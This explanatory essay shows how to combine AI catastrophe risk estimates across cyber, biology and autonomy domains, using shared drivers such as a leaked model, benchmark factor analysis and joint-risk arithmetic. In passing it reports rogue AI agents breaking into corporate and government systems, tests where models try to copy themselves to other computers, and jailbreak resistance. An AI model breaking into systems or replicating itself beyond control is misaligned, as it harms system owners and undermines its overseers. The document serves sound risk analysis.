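Suppose a cyber catastrophe happens and nobody knows whether a model has leaked. The catastrophe is evidence of a leak, because slightly more than half of all cyber catastrophes happen in leak years. The probability of a biological catastrophe in the same year therefore rises to 5.7%, three times the domain estimate, although the cyberattack did nothing to cause one. If everyone had already known about the leak, the biological probability would have been 10% both before and after the cyberattack.

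The assumption that domains are independent once the driver is known can fail. The map may be missing another shared cause, such as a group interested in both cyber and biological attacks. Or the driver may be defined too broadly. "A model leaked" covers both a mediocre model and an excellent one, so even after a confirmed leak, a cyber catastrophe suggests that the model was one of the better ones and that the biological risk is higher too. One check is to ask specialists whether a catastrophe in one domain would change their estimate for another even if they already knew the state of the driver. If it would, the map needs another box or arrow, or more states for the driver.

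### Common causes and chain reactions

Safety engineers already have terms for some of these patterns. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, define a common cause failure as one in which the same underlying problem, such as a flood, makes several systems fail at nearly the same time. In a common mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. A leaked model that contributes to both a blackout and a pandemic is a common cause. A common mode failure would be the same AI agent deleting patient records at several hospitals that use it.

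In a triggered chain, one crisis leads to another. For example, a cyberattack could disable the system doctors use to report infections, so that an outbreak the authorities would otherwise have contained becomes a pandemic. The map then needs an arrow from the cyber node to the biological node, and the two domains are no longer independent given the leak.

Common causes and chains can both make catastrophes fall in the same years, so dates alone may not distinguish them. They differ in what happens when someone prevents the first crisis. Suppose a leaked model enables both a cyberattack on the grid and a pandemic. If the grid operator stops the hackers, the pandemic is as likely as before because the model is still in circulation. In a chain, the cyberattack itself helps cause the pandemic, so stopping it makes the pandemic less likely, and a cyber safeguard has some value in the biological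 domain.

Chains can also reduce risk. After a cyber catastrophe, governments might restrict access to the strongest models for the rest of the year, which would make a biological attack harder. An analyst who maps only the links that increase risk will overestimate the joint risk.

### Why autonomy appears twice

Autonomy needs two boxes on the map. One is for the ability of AI systems to act for long periods without supervision, which is a driver, and the other is for the autonomy catastrophe itself. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about an early Google DeepMind safety framework, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. They describe research ability as a potential common cause of the other three risks, and autonomy as a potential common cause of many other harms. They also note that autonomy can be harmless or beneficial, as when a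 system searches for signs of cancer, so the strength of the arrow from autonomy to harm depends on how people use autonomous systems.

An AI agent that can run for days without help would let one hacker attack many more targets. It could also do some of the planning for someone trying to make a biological weapon. A person directs the agent in both cases, so any resulting catastrophe belongs to the cyber or biological domain, and autonomy counts only as a cause.

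The events of 2026 show the other role. Pazzanese reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems. None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, but if one had been, it would have counted as an autonomy catastrophe because no human directed it.

An arrow from rogue agents to the cyber domain can still make sense. For example, an agent's break-in might expose passwords that a criminal gang later uses to cause a blackout. The blackout is a separate cyber event because people carry it out, even though an autonomy incident triggered it.

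AI research is also hard to map, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. The usual solution is to give each year its own boxes, with an arrow from this year's research ability to next year's skills.

### How one existing method handles correlation

Ziosi and colleagues observe that researchers have done little to apply established risk methods to the most advanced AI. The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues is one of the more detailed attempts. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors write scenarios, rate the harm of each on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale, and look up the resulting risk level, from 0 to 9.

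The framework handles dependence between the steps of a single scenario well, because assessors can multiply the probability that an ability exists by the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and then by the probability of harm if they do.

"Correlation" has a narrower meaning in the framework than in a calculation of joint risk. The framework lists it as one of 26 "propagation operators", or ways a risk can spread, and defines it as harm that tests of a system may miss but that emerges when many users or copies make similar decisions. In one example, careless developers use an AI system to write code, and security weaknesses become correlated across critical infrastructure. This is a shared driver of risk, but it differs from the probability that a cyber and a biological catastrophe happen in the same year.

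Assessors can also examine features of a system in pairs and add a scenario if two of them are more dangerous together. The workbook's "total maximum risk level" is the highest level that any part of the assessment received. Wisakanto and colleagues have good reason to take the highest level, since an average could hide a severe risk. But a system with one level-7 scenario gets the same total as one with level-7 scenarios in all three domains, whether or not those scenarios share a cause.

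Bayesian networks are optional in this framework. Wisakanto and colleagues consider them particularly promising for overlapping risks, but leave it to future research to develop easier tools for building them and methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems. For now, the framework is more useful for finding shared causes than for calculating their effect on total risk.

### Do shared skills matter if the other obstacles differ?

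A sceptic could accept that one model brings all these skills and still doubt that the catastrophes are closely linked. A lack of general skills may rarely be what stops people. A weapon maker also needs materials and practical laboratory experience, and a hacker needs a vulnerable target. An AI system would need some tendency to act against its developers. A leaked model supplies none of these, and most people who download one don't want to kill anyone.

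Some evidence supports this view. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, access to AI made no clear difference to how many completed the core tasks. The article in CTC Sentinel also finds that many of the AI threats people expect from terrorists are still hypothetical.

The network shows how much the objection matters. If materials and laboratory work are still obstacles, a leak might raise the chance of a biological catastrophe only from 1% to 1.5%. Hackers and weapon makers still get the same skills on the same day, and all the other invented numbers stay the same. But learning of a cyber catastrophe then raises the biological probability only from 1.05% to about 1.26%, a factor of 1.2 instead of 3. So skills can arrive together while the catastrophes remain close to independent, and a strong correlation between test scores is poor evidence of a strong dependence between catastrophes.

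The objection is weaker for cyber and autonomy than for pairs that include biology. Cyberattacks and the early stages of an AI system's escape both take place on computers and require no purchased materials or laboratory skills. General skill is therefore more likely to be the limiting factor in both, so dependence between cyber and autonomy is probably stronger than between either one and biology.

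The obstacles can also change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites recent research suggesting that AI may pose a greater biological weapons risk than earlier studies found. It also cites a warning that AI could help armed groups troubleshoot failed experiments. If that is right, the general skill of correcting errors also lowers the laboratory barrier. The trial is evidence against a large effect, but only for older models.

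Intent can also overlap between domains, since a war can give many groups a reason to attack by any available means. Some of these groups already use AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, describes how the jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of combat and daily operations. Using AI this way is still very different from trying to start a pandemic, and an analyst shouldn't treat every group that uses AI as a potential source of all three catastrophes.

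The map should give materials, laboratory skill and other local obstacles their own boxes, with arrows only to the domains they affect. A biologist can then estimate the chance of a biological catastrophe with and without the leak, given existing laboratories and materials, without having to guess how closely cyber and biological risks are correlated. Specialists in the other two domains can do the same.

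## Measuring how far dangerous abilities rise together

General skills are near the top of the map, with arrows to all three domains. There is more data on them than on any other shared cause, because testers run the same benchmarks on hundreds of models. If models that do well on hacking tests also do well on biology tests, an advance in one domain is a reason to expect an advance in the other.

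Researchers usually check whether dangerous abilities rise together with factor analysis. The method dates to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply it to AI by analyzing each model's scores on a set of tests as they would a person's.

### Factor analysis in a small example

Here are invented scores, in percent, for eight models on three tests.

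| Model | Hacking | Biology | Long unsupervised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Older 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Older 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Older 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Newer 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Newer 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Newer 3 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Newer 4 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average (50 here) from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread (about 22 here). The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Every pair in this table has a correlation of 0.8.

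The analyst then looks for the weighted sum of the three scores on which the models differ most, which is called the first principal component. All the pairs are equally correlated here, so the weights are equal and the component is simply a model's average score. When *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, and *r* isn't negative, the first component holds this share of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation, added up over the tests):

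share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

For the table this is (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or 87%, so one number per model captures most of the differences between models.

Three unrelated tests would still give a share of 33%, and two would give 50%, so the share is not a correlation, and a high share means less when there are only a few tests.

Factor analysis in the strict sense adds a model of where the scores come from:

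score = loading × general ability + a part specific to that test

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on general ability. If the tests share only general ability, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings, here 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8. This is the same structure as the network with one shared cause, with general ability in place of the leaked model.

### What studies of ordinary benchmarks find

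Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot had scores on all twelve tests for 96 configurations, each being one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The average correlation between tests was 0.79, for which the formula above gives a first-component share of 81%, so the average correlation and the observed share convey much the same information.

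*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. This is not a fully independent replication, because the scores again came from Artificial Analysis.

Test scores do seem to have some structure beyond the single factor. Zhu hid each of four tests of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The result is modest, because this advantage disappeared with a different family of statistical methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and then examined where the scale predicted badly. Anthropic's models did better than predicted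 on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, and Google's did the opposite. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that companies specialise.

The exact percentages depend a lot on method. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 subtasks of one reasoning benchmark across a large sample of models. A standard analysis gave a main factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for flattening near the bottom and top of a test, the same data gave three sizeable factors, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of common variance similarly ranges from about 60% to 95%, depending on the type of correlation and on whether the analysis adjusts for release date. Risk models therefore shouldn't rely on the 79.4% figure being right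 to the nearest ten points.

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor, *G*, is getting weaker. On four tests, the first component's share was 79% for models released up to February 2023. It rose to 92% over the following year, when developers mostly improved their models by making them bigger, and fell to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge.

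If that pattern held for hazards, the domains would be growing less correlated. But the rise starts with only three models and the fall ends with four, and with so few models even unrelated scores can produce a large first component. When Krakauer added models to the sample one at a time, the share stayed above 90%. The near-zero correlation comes from a separate comparison of pairs of tests, in which a pair needed only five models in common. Many models were also close to full marks on HumanEval by then, which left little variation for other tests' scores to correlate with.

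Krakauer offers one more piece of evidence for specialisation, though much of it is an effect of arithmetic. After the first component was removed from five tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, as if progress on one test came at the expense of another. But once each model's average is removed, a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on at least one other. With five equally weighted tests, this alone pushes the mean correlation to about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. For instance, competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did coding and school arithmetic.

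### Tests of hazardous knowledge

None of those leaderboard tests measures a hazard. The best-known study connecting such tests to hazards is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), though its models are now very old. It examined which safety benchmarks were just measuring general ability. It scored 26 chat models on general ability, using the first principal component of their results on twelve ordinary benchmarks. It then compared these scores with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help an attacker.

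| Hazardous-knowledge test | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(Ren and colleagues print these as negative percentages because they score the tests so that less knowledge counts as safer.)

These correlations are high but not unusual. The general-ability component explained about 71% of the variance in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical benchmark had a correlation with it of roughly 0.84, the square root of 0.71. The hazardous-knowledge tests followed the same pattern, with models that scored higher overall also scoring higher on questions about pathogens.

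A risk model needs the correlation between biology and cyber scores, which the table doesn't contain. If general ability is the only thing connecting the two, that correlation is the product of their correlations with general ability, 0.875 × 0.860, or about 0.75. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to nearly 1, because the parts of the scores that general ability doesn't explain could be correlated positively or negatively.

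Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what makes a model dangerous. A model that can recognise the right answer among several may still be unable to find a flaw in a live network or work out why an experiment failed. Knowledge is probably the ability that grows most uniformly as developers add training data, so 0.75 may be too high for practical skills. There was no equivalent test for autonomy.

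Safeguards did not improve with general ability. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Ren and colleagues found correlations with general ability of between −0.28 and −0.43. More capable models had more dangerous knowledge and were, if anything, slightly easier to trick. Developers have worked extensively on safeguards since then, so the result may not describe current models, but it suggests that safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

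### Tests of what agents can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems, and its tests cover all three domains. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes fast progress in each of them:

- In cyber, the success rate on tasks for someone with less than a year's experience went from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025 a model completed tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience, which none had done before.
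- In biology, models overtook PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and were ahead by up to 60% in 2025.
- In autonomy, success on software tasks that take a person an hour went from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. Success on simplified self-replication tasks, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, went from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Models improved greatly in all three domains over the same two years, but not at the same pace. They were already beating biologists on written questions when they still failed nearly nine in ten of the beginner-level hacking tasks. Progress was also uneven within biology, where models gave better advice than experts on laboratory problems but could not reliably design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

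A correlation calculated from these trends would be misleading. Each trend follows the best model so far, so it can only rise, and any two rising lines are strongly correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other.

Comparing rates of improvement is slightly more informative. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI derives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one would expect if hacking were largely an application of programming skill. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the cyber trend, while including Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. Cyber skill may have jumped more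 than software skill, but the latest models' exact cyber level is very uncertain because they solve nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, of which there are only six.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first measured it on software and research tasks, then on other kinds of tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that growth was similarly exponential in other domains, but that the absolute time horizons were very different. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

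A correlation does not show such gaps. If two abilities both double every six months and one is at a sixteenth of the other's level, their growth is perfectly correlated, but the weaker one reaches any given level two years later.

Some agentic tests show the effect of a shared skill more directly. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on three tasks that require both biology and software skills, one of which was to program a liquid-handling robot. Every model outperformed the median human expert on every task, although the experts all had at least two years' experience with the programming language. The experts made both biological and programming errors. A model that gets better at coding will therefore get better at parts of biology, even if it learns no new biology.

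Liu and colleagues also found that three of the models refused every request on the task with the clearest potential for misuse. Such refusals make it harder to correlate the scores, because they don't show what a model could do once someone had removed its safeguards. If companies train their models to refuse biological questions more often than cyber ones, the published scores will be less correlated than the underlying skills.

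### Old and new, small and large

In the table of invented scores, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8 across the eight models. The correlation is exactly 0 among the four older models and among the four newer ones, so all of it comes from the gap between the generations. Knowing which of two newer models is better at hacking therefore doesn't help predict which is better at biology.

Real samples of models also mix generations and sizes. The largest models that Ren and colleagues tested had at least 140 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest. In their results, the amount of computing used to train a model predicted its hazardous knowledge about as well as its general ability did.

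Three studies tried to remove these effects by fitting a line or curve that predicts each score from the model's release date or size, then analysing only how far each score was above or below the prediction.

| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
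| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between subtasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

All three figures fall, but each remains substantial. Krakauer's adjusted share corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71. Zhu's result is the least certain because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, which includes zero.

One could object that date and size are not distortions. Newer models really are better at both hacking and biology, and this is exactly why the risks may rise together. That is right as far as the domain estimates go, and a forecast for 2027 should be higher in every domain than one for 2024. But whoever makes the 2027 forecast already knows the date. What remains uncertain is whether progress will be faster or slower than expected, and whether a surprise in cyber would come with one in biology. For that question the adjusted correlations are the better guide.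 (Adjusting for size is more debatable, because nobody knows in advance how large next year's models will be.)

Even the adjusted figures probably overstate how closely abilities move together among the leading models, which differ less in general ability than a whole leaderboard does. The effect is easy to calculate if the parts specific to each test vary as much at the frontier as elsewhere. Let *r* be the correlation in the full sample and *u* the spread of general ability among frontier models, as a fraction of its spread in the full sample. The correlation among frontier models is then:

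*u*²*r* / (*u*²*r* + 1 − *r*)

The correlation of 0.75 estimated above between biology and cyber falls to 0.43 if frontier models are half as spread out as the full sample, and to 0.16 if they are a quarter as spread out.

Test scores can understate how closely dangerous abilities rise together. Random error in the scores weakens correlations. Leading models also often get close to full marks, which hides real differences between them, so a low correlation among these models may just mean that the tests are too easy.

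The number of models is also misleading. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and notes that many are modified versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look much more precise than they are. After controlling for such effects, it found that the gains larger models make on one benchmark can come with losses on another, so even scale does not raise all scores equally.

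### Can developers separate the domains?

The correlation between test scores in different domains describes the models that companies have chosen to build. If a company can remove one dangerous ability and keep the rest, the domains are less tightly connected than the scores suggest, and filtering the training data becomes a useful safeguard for that domain.

The evidence from biology is more encouraging. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biology with potential for misuse out of the training data, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. They also withstood a serious attempt to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on text related to biological threats. But they could still use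 the missing information if a person or a search tool supplied it in the prompt. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much stronger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

Filtering seems to do less in cyber. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills", that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The filtered model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

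Without the filter, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The filter removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. This understates the filter's effect somewhat, because points are harder to gain near the top of a test, and the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Most of the improvement still remained, probably because it came from general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. The filter may also have missed some relevant material, and one score on one test is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

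Filtering can weaken the link between biology and the other two domains more easily than the link between cyber and autonomy. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts that few customers need, whereas finding a flaw in software takes much the same skills as fixing one. Autonomy should be even harder to filter out, because companies are trying to sell AI that can plan and work without supervision.

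### What to put in a risk model

No study has measured the correlation needed for a risk model, which is between unexpected advances in practical hacking, biological and autonomy skills among models released at about the same time. A reasonable working range is 0.2 to 0.7, with a middle value of 0.5. The top is close to Krakauer's date-adjusted figure, and the middle is close to Kearns's size-adjusted one. The bottom allows for the narrower spread of ability among frontier models and for developers who filter their data. This range is a judgement from indirect evidence, and someone who distrusts ordinary benchmarks as a stand-in for dangerous skills could defend a wider one.

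The three pairs can have different values. Cyber and autonomy both depend heavily on software skills, so a value from the upper half of the range suits that pair. Lower values suit the two pairs that include biology, particularly if companies filter biological data.

Whatever the value, it describes skills and must not go into the model as a correlation between catastrophes. Suppose that cyber and biological ability each have an even chance of passing some dangerous level this year, and that the correlation between these two outcomes is 0.7. Then there is a 42.5% chance that both pass it, a 42.5% chance that neither does, and a 15% chance that only one does. Suppose also that a catastrophe has a 10% chance in a domain where ability has passed the level and a 1% chance where it hasn't, and that nothing else connects the domains. Each domain estimate is 5.5%, and the joint risk is:

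0.425 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.425 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.44%

If the skills were unrelated, the joint risk would be 0.30%. Shared skills raise it by nearly half, but the correlation between the catastrophes themselves is only about 0.03, because even very capable models usually don't lead to one. An analyst who entered 0.7 as the correlation between catastrophes would get a joint risk of 3.9%, almost nine times the correct figure.

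## Computing the total with and without a shared driver

To compute a total, an analyst needs the domain estimates and some account of how the domains depend on each other. The main example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and most forecasters would think them far too high. Cyber, biology and autonomy each have a domain estimate of 10% over the same period. The calculation runs twice, once with independent domains and once with a shared driver behind all three.

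### If the domains are independent

The easiest way to find the total risk is to work out the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from 1. Each domain has a 90% chance of getting through the period without a catastrophe. Independent chances multiply, so the chance that all three get through is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The total risk is the remaining 27.1%. For any three independent domains with estimates *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃:

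total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃)

The chance of catastrophes in cyber and biology but not in autonomy is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The other two pairs have the same chance, so the chance of exactly two catastrophes is 2.7%. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The joint risk is the sum of the chances of exactly two and all three, or 2.8%.

The expected number of catastrophes, meaning the average number of domains that have one, is the sum of the domain estimates, 0.3.

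### If the domains share a driver

Now suppose that all three domains share a driver, such as a leaked model, as in the earlier network, though with different numbers. The driver has a 20% chance of arriving during the period. Each catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening if the driver arrives and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. The domains are independent given whether the driver has arrived.

The domain estimates stay where they were:

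0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.08 + 0.02 = 10%

This also checks the inputs. An analyst who accepts the 10%, the 20% and the 40% must use 2.5% for the last number, because no other value gives the correct average.

For the rest, the analyst does the independent calculation twice, once for each state of the driver, and takes the weighted average.

- Total risk: 1 − 0.2 × 0.6³ − 0.8 × 0.975³ = 21.5%
- All three: 0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ = 1.3%
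- Exactly two: 0.2 × (3 × 0.4² × 0.6) + 0.8 × (3 × 0.025² × 0.975) = 5.9%
- Joint risk: 5.9% + 1.3% = 7.2%

The same results may be easier to follow as counts. Imagine the period happening 1,000 times, with the driver arriving in 200 of them.

| Catastrophes in the period | Driver arrives (200) | No driver (800) | All 1,000 | If independent (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 741.5 | 784.7 | 729 |
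| One | 86.4 | 57.0 | 143.4 | 243 |
| Two | 57.6 | 1.5 | 59.1 | 27 |
| Three | 12.8 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 1 |

The total risk of 21.5% is a weighted average of two risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 78% if the driver arrives and 7% if it doesn't.

Two formulas give the total and joint risk for three domains, however the domains depend on each other. They require the pair risks, which are the chances that two particular domains both have a catastrophe, and the chance that all three do.

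total risk = sum of domain estimates − sum of pair risks + chance of all three

joint risk = sum of pair risks − 2 × chance of all three

In the driver case, each pair risk is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025², or 3.25%, and the three pairs add up to 9.75%. The total is 30% − 9.75% + 1.28%, which is 21.5% again. The joint risk is 9.75% − 2 × 1.28%, or 7.2%. Subtracting 1.28% twice corrects for periods with all three catastrophes, which appear in all three pairs but should count only once.

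### Why the total falls while the joint risk rises

The shared driver lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe in a period from 27.1% to 21.5% and raises the chance of more than one from 2.8% to 7.2%. The total is 300 catastrophes per 1,000 periods with or without the driver. But the driver concentrates 240 of them in the 200 periods in which it arrives, leaving 60 for the other 800. As a result, more periods have several catastrophes and fewer have any.

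Put as a formula:

expected number = total risk × average number of catastrophes in a period that has any

The expected number of catastrophes is the probability of at least one multiplied by the average number when at least one occurs. This is 0.271 × 1.11 in the independent case and 0.215 × 1.39 in the driver case, both about 0.3. If the expected number is fixed and periods with a catastrophe have more of them on average, there must be fewer such periods.

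Sienicki and Sienicki similarly state that expected losses in different domains add up to the expected total loss, whether or not the losses are independent, as long as they are in the same units, cover the same period and aren't counted twice. Dependence does change the chance of severe losses in several domains at once.

The effect also occurs outside catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues use the two-event version of the independent formula for an attacker who can get into a network by phishing or through a software flaw. Suppose that half of all targets are careless, with a 60% chance of being breached by each method, and half are careful, with a 20% chance. Each method then works 40% of the time on average, and the formula gives a 64% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 60%, because both methods tend to work on the same careless targets.

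A driver that raises one risk and lowers another, however, makes the catastrophes less likely to happen together, which raises the total. This could happen if the same small group has to choose between a cyberattack and a biological one. A shared driver can also lower the joint risk, the chance of at least two catastrophes, when catastrophes are very likely. With three domain estimates of 90%, the joint risk is 97.2% if the domains are independent and 90% if the catastrophes always happen together. At 10% per domain, a driver that raises all three risks equally always increases the joint risk.

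The driver in this example is also strong. The correlation between catastrophes in any two domains is 0.25, compared with about 0.03 from shared skills alone in the last calculation of the previous section. If materials, laboratory work and intent keep the domains mostly separate, the total would be closer to 27.1% and the joint risk closer to 2.8%.

### If analysts left the driver out

This comparison uses the same 10% domain estimates with and without a shared driver. It is useful for someone who trusts those estimates and wants to know how to combine them, but it misleads anyone whose estimates left out the driver.

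Specialists can easily leave the leak out of their estimates. A biologist asked about the chance of a catastrophe may picture the world as it is now, with the best models behind a company's safeguards, and answer 2.5%. The cyber and autonomy specialists may do the same. That figure may be right for a world without a leak, but each domain estimate should also include the possibility of a leak, which raises it to 10%.

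Three independent risks of 2.5% give a total of 7.3% and a joint risk of 0.18%. Including the shared driver raises these figures to 21.5% and 7.2%, so the analysts who left it out understated the total by a factor of three and the joint risk by a factor of 39. They also put the expected number of catastrophes at 0.075 instead of 0.3. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that interactions can change the losses in each domain, so analysts can't simply carry over expectations from isolated scenarios.

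Whether a shared driver raises or lowers the total risk therefore depends on what it is compared with. Learning that three known 10% risks share a cause lowers the total from 27.1% to 21.5%. Adding a new shared cause to a world with three 2.5% risks raises the total from 7.3% to 21.5%. A government deciding whether to allow something that could become a shared driver, such as the release of a powerful model's weights, faces the second comparison, so the lower total in the first shouldn't reassure it.

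Correcting the mistake can produce others.

| What the analyst does | Domain estimate | Total risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the driver out | 2.5% | 7.3% | 0.18% |
| Includes it in the domain estimates, then assumes independence | 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Includes it in the estimates and in the dependence | 10% | 21.5% | 7.2% |
| Takes estimates that already include it and adds it again | 16% | 37.4% | 9.3% |

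In the last row, the analyst mistakes the 10% figures for the risk without the driver, then allows for a 20% chance that each one rises to 40%. Analysts can also end up with a mix of estimates that include the driver and estimates that don't. If only the cyber team includes it, the estimates are 10%, 2.5% and 2.5%, and the independent formula gives 14.4%, which isn't the right total for any world in the example.

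Asking every team for its risk both with and without the driver avoids these errors, as long as one person or group estimates the driver's probability for all the teams.

### After a first catastrophe

Suppose a cyber catastrophe has happened and nobody knows yet whether the shared driver caused it. The estimated probability of a biological catastrophe stays at 10% if the domains are independent, but rises to 32.5% if they share the driver.

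The counts show why. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 have a cyber catastrophe. In 80 of those the driver arrived (40% of 200), and in 20 it did not (2.5% of 800). The catastrophe has therefore raised the probability of the driver from 20% to 80%. The new biological estimate follows from that:

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 32.5%

The autonomy estimate also rises to 32.5%, and the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the two remaining domains is 52%, compared with 19% if the domains were independent. If a biological catastrophe follows, the autonomy estimate rises only slightly more, to 39.4%, because the driver is by then almost certain and the estimate cannot exceed 40%.

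Good news counts too, though for less. If the period passes without a cyber catastrophe, the biological estimate falls from 10% to 7.5%.

An analyst who left out the shared driver would have put the biological risk at 2.5% before the cyberattack. Believing the domains to be independent, the analyst would keep that estimate afterwards, when the correct figure is 13 times as high.

The 32.5% is only a limited guide because it covers the whole period, and a first catastrophe will usually come partway through. Suppose that the driver is either present from the start or absent throughout, that the risk is spread evenly over time, and that the cyber catastrophe happens exactly halfway through, with no other catastrophe before it. The chance of a biological catastrophe in the remaining half is then about 16%, compared with about 5% if the domains are independent. The shared driver still roughly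 triples the chance, but both figures are lower than they are for the whole period.

The figure also applies only while the cause is unknown. If investigators find that the attackers used a leaked model, the biological estimate goes to 40%. If they can rule out a leak, it drops to 2.5%. Finding the cause of the first catastrophe quickly is therefore worth a lot to people working on the other two hazards, who might not otherwise expect to hear from the cyber investigators at all. (The calculation leaves out anything governments do in response, which could push the risk down.)

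### Limits when the dependence is unknown

Often nobody has numbers for the driver. The domain estimates still put limits on the total:

largest domain estimate ≤ total risk ≤ sum of the domain estimates, or 100% if the sum is higher

The total can't be below the largest estimate, because every period with a catastrophe in that domain counts toward the total. It can't be above the sum of the estimates, which it reaches only if no two catastrophes ever fall in the same period. In the main example, the total ranges from 10%, if the three catastrophes always occur together, to 30%, if no two ever do.

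Good estimates for the three domains fix the total to within a factor of three, but they constrain the joint risk much less. The joint risk could be anywhere from zero to 15%, which is higher than the 10% that results when all three catastrophes always occur together. It reaches 15% when catastrophes occur only in twos, with a 5% chance for each of the three pairs. Each domain belongs to two pairs, so this accounts for its full 10% and leaves no chance of all three occurring together.

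Financial risk managers face a version of the same problem when they know how much each investment might lose but not whether the losses will happen together. In *Model Risk Management*, Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard treat finding limits on the total loss under these conditions as a key problem of risk analysis.

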